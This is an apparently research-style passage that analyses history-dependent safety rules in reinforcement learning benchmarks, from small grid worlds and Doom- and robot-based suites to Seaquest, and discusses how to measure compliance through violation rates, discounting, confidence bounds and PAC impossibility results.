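| Mini Pacman | 8,124 | The ghost acts at random 60% of the time | 100 steps | 1 for the food | Never meet the ghost (2) | 99% |
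| Colour Bomb | 81 (9×9) | 10% slip | 100 steps | 1 at a blue, pink or yellow cell, which ends the episode | Never enter a bomb cell (2); after entering one, stay for one more step (4) | 95% |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 225 (15×15) | 10% slip, none on medic cells | 250 steps | 1 at each coloured goal, then a jump to a random start | The two rules above (2 and 4); after a bomb, recover at a medic cell within ten steps (22) | 97.5% or 99% |

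The agent has the same five actions in every grid: move in one of four directions, or stay. A slip replaces the intended action with one of the other four, each equally likely. If the chance of a slip is 10%, an agent that tries to go left does so 90% of the time and takes each of the other four actions 2.5% of the time. The library gives the full table of transition probabilities for every grid, so a reader can reconstruct the maps exactly.

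Only the two Colour Bomb maps have history-dependent rules. Media Streaming, both versions of Bridge Crossing and Mini Pacman have invariants. Mini Pacman also has by far the most states, so an environment can be large and difficult without testing whether an agent follows a rule about the past.

### Three environments with invariants

In Media Streaming, an agent manages a buffer of data packets. In each step, a packet leaves with 70% probability, and the agent chooses either "fast", which adds a packet with 90% probability, or "slow", which adds one with 10% probability. On average, "fast" raises the level by 0.2 packets and "slow" lowers it by 0.6, so the agent has to choose "fast" three quarters of the time to hold the level steady. Over 40 steps, that means 30 "fast" steps and a penalty of 30 points. The agent can reduce the penalty by running the buffer down. Each time it chooses "slow"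 instead of "fast", it ends the step with 0.8 fewer packets on average, so using up a reserve of eight packets reduces the penalty by about ten points.

The best way to earn reward depends on how many steps remain, although the rule does not depend on the past. Two steps before the end, an agent with three packets left can safely choose "slow", because the buffer cannot run empty in two steps. With 30 steps to go, the same choice is risky. The 20 states record only the level of the buffer, so an agent that counts its steps has an advantage.

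The 40-step time limit also makes the 96% safety target achievable. Even under "fast", the buffer loses a packet without gaining one in about 7% of steps. In an endless episode, a run of such losses long enough to break the rule would eventually occur under any policy, so the safety probability would be zero.

In the two Bridge Crossing maps, the agent must reach a yellow goal cell without entering red lava. Each step next to a single lava cell carries a 1% risk of slipping into it, so ten such steps carry a risk of almost 10%, about twice what the 95% target allows. The agent has to weigh a short route against a safer one, but it only needs to know its current cell to do so.

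In Mini Pacman, the agent has to fetch a piece of food while a ghost chases it. It can change direction only at intersections, or turn around when it faces a wall. The ghost picks a random action with 60% probability and otherwise takes the shortest path towards the agent. The agent must avoid the ghost for the whole episode, even after taking the food, and can end the episode early through an exit in the bottom right corner.

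In Goodall and Belardinelli's count, the 8,124 states cover the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost, but not whether the food is still there. An agent that should fetch the food before heading for the exit may therefore need one bit of memory to plan its route, even though the rule about the ghost requires none.

### The two bomb rules in Colour Bomb

On the 9×9 Colour Bomb map, the simplest rule forbids entering a bomb cell. The second rule allows it, but the agent must then stay on a bomb for one more step before leaving. This rule sets a minimum stay, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues set a maximum. An agent that spends exactly two steps on a bomb obeys both the second rule and theirs.

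In an example from *LTL Safety Colour Bomb*, a tutorial for the MASA-Safe-RL library, the agent moves right four times from its start and lands on a bomb. This already violates the first rule. Under the second rule, the automaton moves from state 0 ("no bomb") to state 1 ("just arrived"). If the agent goes left next, the automaton enters state 3, the violation state. If the agent instead stays for one step, the automaton moves to state 2. The agent may then leave, which returns the automaton to state 0.

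On a slippery floor, the "stay" action fails 10% of the time, so about one in ten visits to a bomb cell with no wall or other bomb beside it leads to a violation. With a target of 95%, an agent could deliberately enter such a cell in at most half of its episodes. The second rule therefore allows little use of bombs as shortcuts.

The second rule helps much more when the agent lands on a bomb by accident. Suppose the agent walks past ten bomb cells, with a 2.5% chance of slipping onto each. If every contact is a violation, the agent breaks the rule about 22% of the time. Under the second rule, it can usually recover by staying, so the risk falls to about 2.5%.

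This recovery requires hardly any memory. A memoryless agent can choose "stay" on every bomb cell. Its first "stay" fails as often as any other agent's, and after that it has met its obligation and remains there until a slip pushes it off. It spends about ten steps on the bomb, compared with about two for an agent that tracks when it may leave. An episode of up to 100 steps often leaves enough time for this delay, so a high safety probability under the second rule is weak evidence that an agent uses the automaton.

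### The medic rule, step by step

The 15×15 map, Colour Bomb V2, has five possible starting cells, goals in five colours, and medic cells. When the agent reaches a goal, it collects the reward and jumps to a random starting cell. The episode continues, so the agent can reach many goals in 250 steps. The first two bomb rules also exist for this map. The third requires an agent that has touched a bomb to reach a medic cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps of touching the bomb.

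The tutorial contains one violating episode, in which the agent moves down four times, lands on a bomb and stays there for eleven steps. The table also shows an obedient episode, constructed for comparison, in which the agent takes three steps to get from the bomb to a medic cell. "Clock" is the number of steps since the agent landed on the bomb.

| Steps since the bomb | Obedient: cell | Obedient: automaton | Violating: cell | Violating: automaton |
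|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Empty | Nothing due | Empty | Nothing due |
| 0 | Bomb | Clock at 0 | Bomb | Clock at 0 |
| 1 | Empty | Clock at 1 | Bomb | Clock at 1 |
| 2 | Empty | Clock at 2 | Bomb | Clock at 2 |
| 3 | Medic | Clock at 3, first medic step done | Bomb | Clock at 3 |
| 4 | Medic | Nothing due | Bomb | Clock at 4 |
| 5 to 8 | Empty | Nothing due | Bomb | Clock at 5 to 8 |
| 10 | Empty | Nothing due | Bomb | Violated |

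The table skips step 9 because when the violation occurs depends on how one reads the deadline. If both medic steps must fall within the ten steps, an agent that is not on a medic cell at step 9 can no longer comply, since only one step remains. If the agent only has to arrive by step 10 and may finish its stay later, it can still comply at step 9. The wording "all within" supports the first reading. Under either reading, the agent has broken the rule by step 10.

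Touching a bomb again does not extend the deadline for an obligation that is already running. The wording leaves this open, but in the violating episode the agent touches a bomb at every step while it waits. If each contact restarted the clock, the deadline would never arrive, yet the automaton reaches its violation state.

Two features of the map interact with this rule. The first is that the agent jumps to a starting cell after reaching a goal, while the episode and the clock continue. An agent that touches a bomb, reaches a goal seven steps later and jumps to a distant starting cell may have no medic cell within reach. In that case, the agent earns the reward for the goal but will almost certainly violate the constraint, and it cannot foresee this if it sees only its current cell.

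The second is that medic cells are not slippery. *Colour Bomb Grid World*, MASA-Safe-RL's reference page for the three maps of this family, includes this detail, but the appendix of *RECREG* does not. An agent that chooses "stay" on a medic cell always remains there. This makes recovery reliable, but it also removes the slips that moved the memoryless agent off the bomb cell. A memoryless agent that always stays on medic cells never leaves and earns no more rewards. If it leaves with a probability of 5% at each step, it cuts its treatment short in 5% of visits and stays for 20 steps on average. An agent with the automaton's state stays for as long as the rule requires and then resumes collecting rewards.

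An agent therefore benefits more clearly from memory under the medic rule than under the other bomb rule. It still does not need memory, because it can obey all three rules by never touching a bomb. The safety probability alone cannot distinguish an agent that recovers well from one that avoids bombs, but the reward can if the shorter routes pass over or close to bombs. They probably do on this map, since the model-free version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method earned an average return of about 21 under the ban on bombs and 26 under the medic rule, with a safety probability of 98% in both cases.

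A third map, Colour Bomb V3, has five copies of the same 15×15 layout, one for each colour. Only goals of the current copy's colour give a reward. The state includes the copy's number, which gives 1,125 states in all, so the agent never has to remember which colour it is looking for. A designer could hide the number to test that kind of memory.

### Where the paper and the code disagree

The appendix of *RECREG* is the most complete description of these environments, but it contradicts itself in several places. The library's documentation resolves most of the contradictions.

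The printed formulas for the two history-dependent rules are much weaker than the sentences beside them. The formula for staying on a bomb is true of every trace. The formula for the medic rule is

$$B \to F_{\le 10}(M \to XM),$$

where $B$ stands for "bomb" and $M$ for "medic". Without an "always" in front, it applies only to the first step of the episode. Adding one would not be enough, because "if the agent is on a medic cell, it is on one in the next step as well" is true whenever the agent is somewhere else. An agent on a bomb cell satisfies it on the spot and never has to look for a medic. A formula that matches the sentence is

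$$G\big(B \to F_{\le 9}(M \wedge XM)\big),$$

with a 9 because the second medic step must come no later than the tenth step. The experiments themselves did not depend on the printed formulas, since the library runs the hand-built automata.

The appendix also introduces Colour Bomb V2 as a 9×9 grid but then lists 15×15 locations and 225 states. The documentation matches the later figures, so 9×9 is a mistake.

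The description of the environment assigns the 22-state automaton to the medic rule. In a separate experiment on training techniques, however, Goodall and Belardinelli assign it to "Property 2", which elsewhere is the rule about staying on a bomb. In the tutorial, the violation state is number 3 for the staying rule and number 21 for the medic rule. Counting from 0, this gives 4 and 22 states, so the description of the environment is right. It is unclear which rule the agents in the separate experiment had to follow, because the text names one rule and gives the automaton size of the other.

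The target safety probability for Colour Bomb V2 is 97.5% in the appendix and 99% in the tables of results. This discrepancy matters more than the other errors because several reported results meet the first target but miss the second.

One column of results is headed "ColourWorld", a name that does not appear in the descriptions. It probably refers to Colour Bomb with the plain ban on bombs, rather than to MASA-Safe-RL's *Colour Grid World*, another 9×9 grid with a 10% slip. The paper has nine sets of learning curves and nine columns of results, and once the other eight pairs are matched, only this column and the curves for that version of Colour Bomb remain.

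### What small grids allow and leave out

On a map of this size, a researcher can compute exactly, rather than estimate, the lowest probability of a violation that any agent could achieve from each starting cell. With the medic rule, Colour Bomb V2 has at most 225 × 22 = 4,950 product states. Each has five actions with at most five outcomes each, so one pass over all of them takes about 124,000 multiplications. Repeating the pass for each of the 250 steps, from the last to the first, takes about 31 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in seconds.

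This calculation is a form of model checking, in which a program uses a complete model of the system to verify a property. A related calculation, a linear program, gives the highest reward an agent can earn within a given limit on violations. With both numbers, a researcher can tell whether an agent with a safety probability of 97% learned badly or did as well as the slippery floor allows. Comparing learning methods only with each other would not show this, because all of them may be far from the optimum.

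Before anyone trains an agent, a program can also check whether any cell requires different actions in different automaton states. If none does, the map does not test memory.

The computing time for these calculations grows quickly. On Colour Bomb V2 with its third rule, Goodall and Belardinelli measured their method at about 2,000 steps per second without model checking during training, and at about 525 when it checked an estimated model exactly at every step. On Mini Pacman, the speed fell from about 2,600 steps per second to 250. Mini Pacman has 8,124 states, since the agent and the ghost each have roughly 90 combinations of position and direction. A second ghost would raise the number of states to around 730,000.

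The grids also make the agent's task easier in ways unrelated to size. The labels are always correct, because the program looks up each cell's contents in a table. A robot with a camera would sometimes overlook a bomb, and its automaton would then not start the clock. The agent also has to follow only one bomb rule at a time, whereas a hospital robot would have many rules whose deadlines could conflict.

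The choice of rules is also narrow. The history-dependent rules on the library's Colour Bomb maps concern how long the agent stays somewhere or how soon it responds, and the longest deadline is ten steps. Neither map comes with a precedence rule such as "do not enter A before B", a limit on the total number of visits, or a trigger whose effect lasts for the rest of the episode. An agent could do well on the existing rules even if it forgot events from a hundred steps earlier. The missing rules would be easy to add to the library, since the precedence rule needs an automaton with only three states and the maps already have enough labels to express it.

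## Do the larger safety benchmarks contain rules of this kind?

The larger suites replace small grids with simulated robots and three-dimensional games, but hardly any of their safety rules depend on history. The cost of a step depends on the current state and action, as in a standard CMDP. This works for hazards and speed limits, and the suites list no rule such as "do not enter A before B". Some of their tasks do require memory, but mainly because the agent cannot see everything around it.

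### From AI Safety Gridworlds to CRAX

DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, an early collection of test environments, in 2017. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) describes them as two-dimensional grids that the agent can see in full. The problems they cover include safe interruptibility (whether the agent lets people switch it off) and distributional shift (whether it still behaves well when its surroundings differ from those in training). Neither is a rule about the order or timing of events.

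Safety Gym, which OpenAI published in 2019, is closer to the CMDP model. A simulated robot moves around a floor to reach goals, and incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area or disturbs a fragile vase. Goodall and Belardinelli write its constraints as invariants with two-state automata. In the task PointGoal1, a simple vehicle drives to one goal after another under the rule $G\,\neg hazard$. For the harder PointGoal2, they write $G\,\neg(hazard \wedge vase)$, which is violated only when the vehicle is in a hazard and touching a vase at the same moment. They probably meant "or", but both versions are invariants.

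*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, more tasks and better images. Its main constraints concern speed, pillars, hazards, boundary walls, vases and moving objects called gremlins. A few of these seem to involve the past. Crossing a boundary wall has a cost only in the outward direction, but the agent can tell when it is about to do this from which side it is on and where its next move leads. Displacing a vase also has a cost, and whether a vase has moved depends on where it stood before, but an agent can avoid this cost without knowing the earlier position if it never touches the vase.

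In the suite's Button task, the robot must press a series of buttons in order. This order is part of the task, not the safety rule, and the environment highlights the next button, so the robot doesn't have to remember it.

A speed limit is an invariant if the agent receives its speed as a number. In the image-based tasks, a single image does not show how fast the robot is moving, so the agent has to compare successive images. It needs memory to work out the current state, but the rule is the same.

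CRAX, a suite from June 2026, runs its simulations on graphics processors. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report that this makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites that use ordinary processors. The suite has eight tasks and five kinds of constraint, on hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground, and boundaries. All five depend on the present moment. In Spider Lift, for instance, a many-legged robot incurs a cost whenever a restricted leg touches the ground, and each higher difficulty level restricts one more leg. CRAX has no constraint that requires a count, such as a rule that no leg may stay on the ground for more than three steps in a row.

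The cost budget is not a count rule either. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, so the agent doesn't have to track its total cost within an episode. It would have to if the limit applied to every episode. PPOSauté, one of the learning methods they test, adds a safety budget to the observed state, much as the product MDP adds the state of an automaton.

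### HASARD and things out of sight

HASARD is the most relevant of these suites because its designers say its tasks require memory. The six tasks run on the engine of Doom, a first-person shooting game from the 1990s. The agent sees a 160×120 image covering 90 degrees of its surroundings, with a status bar showing armour, weapons, keys, ammunition and health. An episode lasts up to 2,100 time steps, or one minute of play.

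In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. At the two higher difficulty levels, the lights go out periodically and the items become invisible. The agent can then stand still, walk from memory or look for night-vision goggles. Its memory becomes incomplete in the dark, because four new harmful items appear at random places about every 3.5 seconds. The rule ("never pick up a harmful item") is an invariant, although remembering where the items are helps the agent obey it.

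The cost in Armament Burden depends more directly on past actions. The agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone, and exceeding its carrying capacity has a cost. If $W$ is the weight it carries and $c$ its capacity, the cost of a step is

$$k \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, W - c)}{c},$$

where $k$ is 1 on a step when the agent picks up a weapon and 0.1 on any other step. An agent that picks up a weapon and ends up 50% over its capacity incurs a cost of 0.5 at once, then 0.05 on every step until it delivers or drops its load.

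The load is a running total of earlier pickups, but the simulator stores this total in its state. The agent can also infer much of it from the picture, because the status bar shows weapons and an overloaded agent moves more slowly. The highest level adds decoys, such as backpacks, which have weight but bring no reward. Tomilin and colleagues do not list decoys among the items the status bar displays, so an agent that remembers picking them up has an advantage. The paper lists the heaviest weapon's weight as 1.0 in one place and 6.0 in another, so the code is a safer source for the weights when rebuilding the task.

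Detonator's Dilemma has a similar hidden total. The agent shoots explosive barrels while neutral creatures wander among them, and each creature's death has a cost of 1. Creatures start with 10 to 100 health points, depending on the species, so whether an explosion kills one depends on the damage it has already taken, which the status bar does not show. An agent that remembers earlier hits could judge this risk better, although it could also simply avoid hurting any creature.

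Two other tasks have delayed costs, which are easy to confuse with history-dependent rules. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies, and a rocket may kill a bystander some time after the shot. In Precipice Plunge, the agent descends into a cave, and the damage on landing depends on where the fall began. The first 96 units of a fall do no damage, and each further unit removes 0.1 health points. At the easiest level, each step of the staircase is 24 units high, so a drop of four steps is harmless and a drop of five removes 2.4 points. In both tasks, the agent makes the decisive choice before the delay starts, based on what is in front of it, and remembering the choice afterwards doesn't help it avoid the cost.

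The agents that Tomilin and colleagues tested on HASARD have a recurrent network, so they can retain information over time. They were trained on sequences of 32 steps. If each step is one decision, which lasts four frames, a sequence covers less than four seconds of play. The network may retain information for longer, but the training does little to teach it to do so.

The table compares the suites. "Sensor readings" are numbers such as the robot's speed or its distance from nearby objects.

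| Suite | What the agent observes | Example of a cost or problem | Does obeying the rule require memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | The whole grid | Letting people switch the agent off | Probably not |
| Safety Gym (2019) | Sensor readings or simple images | Entering a hazard | No, except for hazards outside the picture |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Sensor readings or images | Moving too fast | Only with images, which do not show speed |
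| HASARD (2025) | First-person images with a status bar | Carrying too much weight | Sometimes, for things the picture does not show |
| CRAX (2026) | Sensor readings, or images from the robot's or an outside camera | Touching the ground with a restricted leg | Only with images, to estimate speed or recall hidden hazards |

### Adding a rule to an existing game

A researcher can add a history-dependent rule to any environment whose internal state a program can read. As in MASA-Safe-RL, the program computes the labels after every step, and a rule automaton turns them into a cost. In Goodall and Belardinelli's version for image-based tasks, the program stores this cost with the image, action and reward, and the agent later learns from these records.

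Some researchers add such penalties without an automaton. Tomilin and colleagues mention work with the driving simulator CARLA that penalises excessive lane changes. If "excessive" means too many within a certain period, this is a sliding-window rule.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main example is the Atari game Seaquest. The player steers a submarine, rescues divers, and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. The submarine's oxygen runs down under water and refills only at the surface. The agent sees a 64×64 colour image, scaled down from 210×160 pixels, and chooses from 18 joystick actions. Each step covers four frames, so an episode of 27,000 steps lasts half an hour at the console's 60 frames per second. With a probability of 25%, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The result of an action can therefore depend on the previous action, which the image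 does not show.

The two rules use four labels: *surface*, *diver*, *out-of-oxygen* and *hit*. One rule, here called the carrying rule, allows the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard, and also forbids it to run out of oxygen or be hit by an enemy:

$$G\big((\mathit{surface} \wedge X\,\neg \mathit{surface}) \to G(\mathit{surface} \to \mathit{diver})\big) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg \mathit{out\text{-}of\text{-}oxygen} \;\wedge\; G\,\neg \mathit{hit}$$

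The submarine starts at the surface without any divers, so the condition before the first arrow is meant to delay the ban on being at the surface without a diver until after the first dive. As printed, the formula applies the ban one step too early. The inner "always" starts at the last step before the dive, when the submarine is still at the surface without a diver, so the first dive of every game breaks the rule. An $X$ in front of the inner $G$ would fix this.

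The smallest automaton for the printed formula has five states, the number Goodall and Belardinelli report. The corrected formula needs only four, so the reported size is no evidence that their code contains the correction. Their code is private, but they offer it on request.

When the submarine surfaces with six divers, the game unloads all of them. If the label *diver* becomes false while the submarine is still at the surface, a successful delivery of all six also breaks the rule. A rule that checks for a diver only when the submarine arrives would avoid this problem.

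The other rule, the deadline rule, is $G(\mathit{diver} \to F_{\le 30}\, \mathit{surface})$. Thirty steps are 120 frames, so the submarine has two seconds to reach the surface after picking up a diver.

The deadline rule also depends on what *diver* means. In the carrying rule, the label has to mean that a diver is aboard, but Goodall and Belardinelli explain the deadline rule in terms of picking one up. The two readings give different deadlines when the submarine surfaces with, say, three divers, because the game removes one and leaves two aboard. A new countdown starts as soon as the submarine dives again if the label means "aboard", but only when it reaches another diver if the label means "just picked up".

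Goodall and Belardinelli name the labels in their Seaquest set-up but do not explain how the program obtains them. The program could read them from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which hold the submarine's position, its oxygen level and the number of divers aboard. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that runs Atari games for research, gives programs access to these bytes. A program could also work out the labels from the image, though less reliably.

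### Three checks for memory

The exact check that works on small grids compares the best actions in different automaton states, but Seaquest and the three-dimensional suites are too large for it. Three simpler checks can still show that an environment does not test memory, even if its rule depends on history.

If the observation already shows the relevant past, the agent doesn't have to remember it. Seaquest, for example, displays an oxygen bar and an icon for each diver aboard, which is all the agent needs to follow the carrying rule. However, scaling shrinks the picture by a factor of 2.5 horizontally and 3.3 vertically, and if the agent can no longer make out the icons, it has to remember its pickups. A designer could also force it to remember them by blanking out the icons.

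For the deadline rule, the icons show that a diver is aboard but not for how long. The oxygen bar gives a rough upper limit on that time, since the submarine cannot have picked up a new diver before its last visit to the surface. Without a clock, an agent can obey the rule by heading for the surface as soon as an icon appears, as long as it never picks up a diver too deep to get back in time. A clock would let it use the remaining steps to shoot a shark or rescue a second diver. As with the medic rule in Colour Bomb V2, the agent can be safe without memory, but memory helps it earn more reward.

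In HASARD's Armament Burden, the status bar and the agent's speed reveal most of the load, except for the decoys. The hazard tasks in Safety-Gymnasium fail this check more fundamentally, because past events don't affect whether entering a hazard has a cost.

An agent that only pursues reward may also obey a rule anyway. In Seaquest, the submarine loses a life if it surfaces without a diver, runs out of oxygen or collides with an enemy, so Goodall and Belardinelli note that the carrying rule is closely aligned with "ideal" gameplay. An agent they trained without any constraint broke it about 5 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 18 times for the deadline rule. The deadline rule conflicts with the reward because the game gives a bonus for surfacing with six divers, and collecting that many usually takes far longer than two seconds.

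Rules about the present can conflict with reward just as strongly. In Armament Burden, heavier weapons earn more, and at the easiest level an agent that ignored costs reached an average cost of 109, about twice the limit of 50. On Safety Gym's PointGoal1, a similar agent broke the rule on almost 6% of its steps. This conflict shows that the agent has to give up some reward to be safe, but not whether it has to remember anything.

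The last check is whether the episode can end before the rule matters. Seaquest's limit of 27,000 steps leaves ample time for a 30-step deadline, but the submarine may not survive that long. If it loses its last life ten steps after picking up a diver, the game ends without a violation of the deadline rule. Losing an earlier life may help, because the replacement submarine starts at the surface. If the program then sets the label *surface* to true, a crash counts as meeting the deadline, because the deadline rule, unlike the carrying rule, does not forbid collisions.

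HASARD has an optional mode with hard constraints, in which a violation can end the episode. In its Volcanic Venture task, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items, and in this mode any contact with the lava below is fatal. The rule "after touching lava, return to a platform within ten steps" would have no effect here, because the episode would always end before the agent could obey or break it. In the default mode, the agent starts with 1,000 health points and loses one for each time step on lava, so the rule would have an effect. A similar rule would also work for hazards in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task if the episode continues after a violation. Episodes do continue in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments on Safety Gym, where an unconstrained agent could enter hazards dozens of times in a 1,000-step episode.

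## How is compliance measured?

The violation rate is the number of violations per time step, and the safety probability is the share of episodes in which the agent never breaks its rule. If an agent breaks its rule 50 times in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, its violation rate is 0.0005. Its safety probability is 50% if the violations fall in 50 different episodes, but 99% if they all fall in one. The rate is the better measure when each violation does separate harm, like a scratch on a wall, and the safety probability is better when the first violation is already a disaster.

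A low violation rate per step can still leave a substantial chance of a violation over a long run. If violations occur independently at a rate of 0.0005 per step, an agent has only a 61% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. The rate also depends on what the agent does the rest of the time. An agent that breaks its rule once in 200 steps has a rate of 0.005, but if it then stands still for another 800 steps, its rate falls to 0.001.

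Violations of history-dependent rules are harder to count, because a rule automaton never leaves its violation state once it enters it. A program that counted every step in that state would report a rate close to 1 after an early violation. To count later violations, the program has to reset the automaton, and the designer must choose which state to reset it to. Goodall and Belardinelli report violation rates for Seaquest without defining them. The rates are only a few violations per 10,000 steps, so their program probably counts each violation once.

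They define the safety probability as the probability that no finite beginning of the trace is a bad prefix, and they require it to be at least $1-\epsilon$ from every possible starting state. An average over starting states is a weaker test. If an agent is perfectly safe from four of five equally likely starting cells and 95% safe from the fifth, its average is 99%, but it misses a 99% target from the fifth cell.

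For response rules, an evaluator can also count how often the agent meets its obligations, such as reaching a medic in time after touching a bomb. Unlike the safety probability, this count measures recovery directly.

### When expected cost equals the violation probability

Constrained learning methods limit expected cost. If an episode has an undiscounted cost of 1 when the agent breaks the rule at least once and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. If each violation adds 1 instead, the expected cost is the average number of violations per episode, which is at least as large as the probability of having one. A limit of 0.05 on this average keeps the violation probability at or below 5%, but it may also reject an agent that violates the rule ten times in 1% of its episodes.

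Discounting removes this protection. Suppose an agent breaks its rule at step 100 in 10% of its 250-step episodes. The table shows its cost under different conventions, with a discount factor of 0.99 where one applies.

| Cost convention | Cost of a violating episode | Average over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, once, no discount | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1, once, discounted | $0.99^{100} = 0.366$ | 0.037 |
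| 1 on every step from the violation on, no discount | 151 | 15.1 |
| 1 on every step from the violation on, discounted | 28.6 | 2.86 |

With a limit of 0.05, the agent passes under the second convention and fails under the other three, although its behavior is the same. The effect grows as the discount factor falls. At 0.9, an agent can break the rule at step 29 of every episode and still pass, because $0.9^{29} = 0.047$.

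Rules with deadlines add their own delay. In Seaquest, a violation of the deadline rule appears only 30 steps after the pickup. Two of the constrained methods that Goodall and Belardinelli tested on the game used a cost discount of 0.95, so at the time of the pickup, a missed deadline counts for about a fifth of its full cost ($0.95^{30} = 0.21$).

In the grid worlds, Goodall and Belardinelli set the cost limit of these methods to one minus the target safety probability, so a 95% target gives a limit of 0.05. This cost limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability of a violation only under the first convention in the table. They instead use the per-step cost in the last two rows, with cost discounts between 0.9 and 0.99. They do not specify whether the limit applies to the discounted sum, so a reader cannot tell what share of episodes could contain a violation under a limit of 0.05.

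### Eventual discounting

Eventual discounting corrects the bias in favour of late violations. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, take it from earlier work by Voloshin and others and use it for tasks. The agent earns a reward whenever the task's automaton is in an accepting state, and the discount depends on how many such visits there have been, not on how much time has passed:

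$$\sum_t \gamma^{\,j_t}\, r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere, and $j_t$ is the number of visits up to step $t$.

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the same idea to the violation state, so discounting starts only when the violation occurs. The costs from then on are $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, which add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ whether the violation came at step 10 or step 10,000. The expected cost is therefore the violation probability divided by $1-\gamma$, and a policy that minimises one also minimises the other. For the agent in the table, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an expected cost of 10, and multiplying by 0.01 recovers the true 10%.

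The method is only approximate for tasks. An agent that visits an accepting state five times and then gets stuck has failed a task that requires infinitely many visits, but it keeps the reward for those five. Shah and colleagues therefore need a suitable discount factor. A safety rule has no such intermediate cases, because an agent that enters the violation state never leaves it.

The totals are equal only if the costs continue forever. If a program stops adding them up when the episode ends, an early violation again adds more to the total than a late one. A learning algorithm can avoid this by including the estimated cost of all later steps in its update. An evaluator can simply count the episodes with a violation.

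### Training, final policy and reward

An agent may break its rule thousands of times while it learns and hardly ever afterwards. Violations during training may not matter in a simulator, but on a real robot each one does damage. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2* (2026), point out that the guarantees of Lagrangian methods are asymptotic and need not hold throughout training. Shields, by contrast, can restrict the agent from its first step. A report that gives only the final safety probability omits this difference between the two methods.

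Goodall and Belardinelli's scores for the grid worlds fall between the two. They are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs with different random seeds, when the agents are still learning. Under one of the exploration schemes used for Q-learning, agents still pick 5% of their actions at random at that stage, or about five in a 100-step episode. A shield can block a random step onto a bomb that an unshielded agent would take. Testing a frozen policy without exploration would show how much of the gap between two methods comes from these random actions.

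Safety scores also need to appear beside the reward, since an agent that never moves may be perfectly safe. Goodall and Belardinelli print results in grey for methods whose safety falls below the target, and put the best return among the remaining methods in bold. This prevents an unsafe agent from ranking first on reward. It also means that a small difference in safety can disqualify a method, so the precision of the safety estimate matters.

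### How many episodes are enough?

If the true safety probability is $p$ and an evaluator runs $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 0.003. An agent that is exactly 99% safe then has a 42% chance of failing a target of at least 99%, and an agent that is 98.5% safe has a 12% chance of passing.

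Episodes from the same training run are not independent evidence about a learning method, because they share a policy. Suppose nine of ten runs produce agents that never break the rule, and the tenth produces one that breaks it in 10% of episodes. The average safety probability is again 99%, but the standard error across the ten runs is 0.010, three times as large. Goodall and Belardinelli report standard errors across runs, which include this variation.

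When a test finds no violations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. The evaluator can instead calculate how high the violation probability could plausibly be. An agent that violates its rule in 1% of episodes completes $n$ episodes without a violation with probability $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. The evaluator therefore needs about 300 episodes without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%, or 473 episodes if one of them contains a violation. Showing that the probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

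Many of these episodes may be uninformative about a response rule. If an agent touches a bomb in only 2% of them, about six in 300 will test whether it then reaches a medic in time. Even if it succeeds all six times, it might still miss up to 39% of its deadlines, at the same level of confidence. To test recovery, an evaluator should start episodes with the agent on or next to a bomb.

Some methods also have to estimate risks by sampling while they run. In one version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method, a program simulates many continuations of a proposed action and counts the violations. Their bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, requires

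$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon'^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}$$

simulated paths to get within $\epsilon'$ of the true probability, with a chance of at most $\delta'$ of missing. Their settings list an error of 0.0005, a failure probability of 0.0001 and 8,124 paths. For those values the bound requires about 20 million paths, and with 8,124 it guarantees an error of no more than 0.025. The inequality is conservative when violations are rare, so the actual errors were probably smaller, but the formal guarantee does not cover the experiments at the stated accuracy.

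### Why no test can settle an endless future

All these figures are for episodes of limited length, but the safety probability is defined over an infinite trace. For infinite traces, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no learning algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for safety rules, even if the rules are invariants. An algorithm has such a guarantee if, with high probability, all but $N$ of the policies it outputs are close to optimal. $N$ can depend on the size of the environment and the rule, the desired accuracy and the desired confidence, but not on the transition probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't know.

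The proof uses an environment that is like two rooms. The agent starts in the first and can either stay or move permanently to the second. One room is always safe. In the other, the agent has a small probability $\delta$ of breaking the rule at each step, so it will eventually break it if it stays there. A policy that is nearly optimal when the first room is safe is therefore almost certain to fail when the second is safe, and vice versa.

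If $\delta$ is one in a million, an algorithm that takes 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of encountering no violation in either room. Its data are then the same whichever room is dangerous. Among its first $2N+1$ policies, at least $N+1$ would have to be right for the first case and at least $N+1$ for the second. This is impossible because no policy is right for both. A larger $N$ doesn't help, because there is always a $\delta$ small enough that the algorithm would probably produce no violations in that many steps.

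Algorithms with PAC guarantees do exist for discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dangerous room has an expected penalty of only about 0.0001, so choosing it is still nearly optimal. The same discounting that hid the late violations in the table makes it possible to learn from a limited sample. Eventual discounting restores the late violations to their full weight, so the impossibility result applies again.

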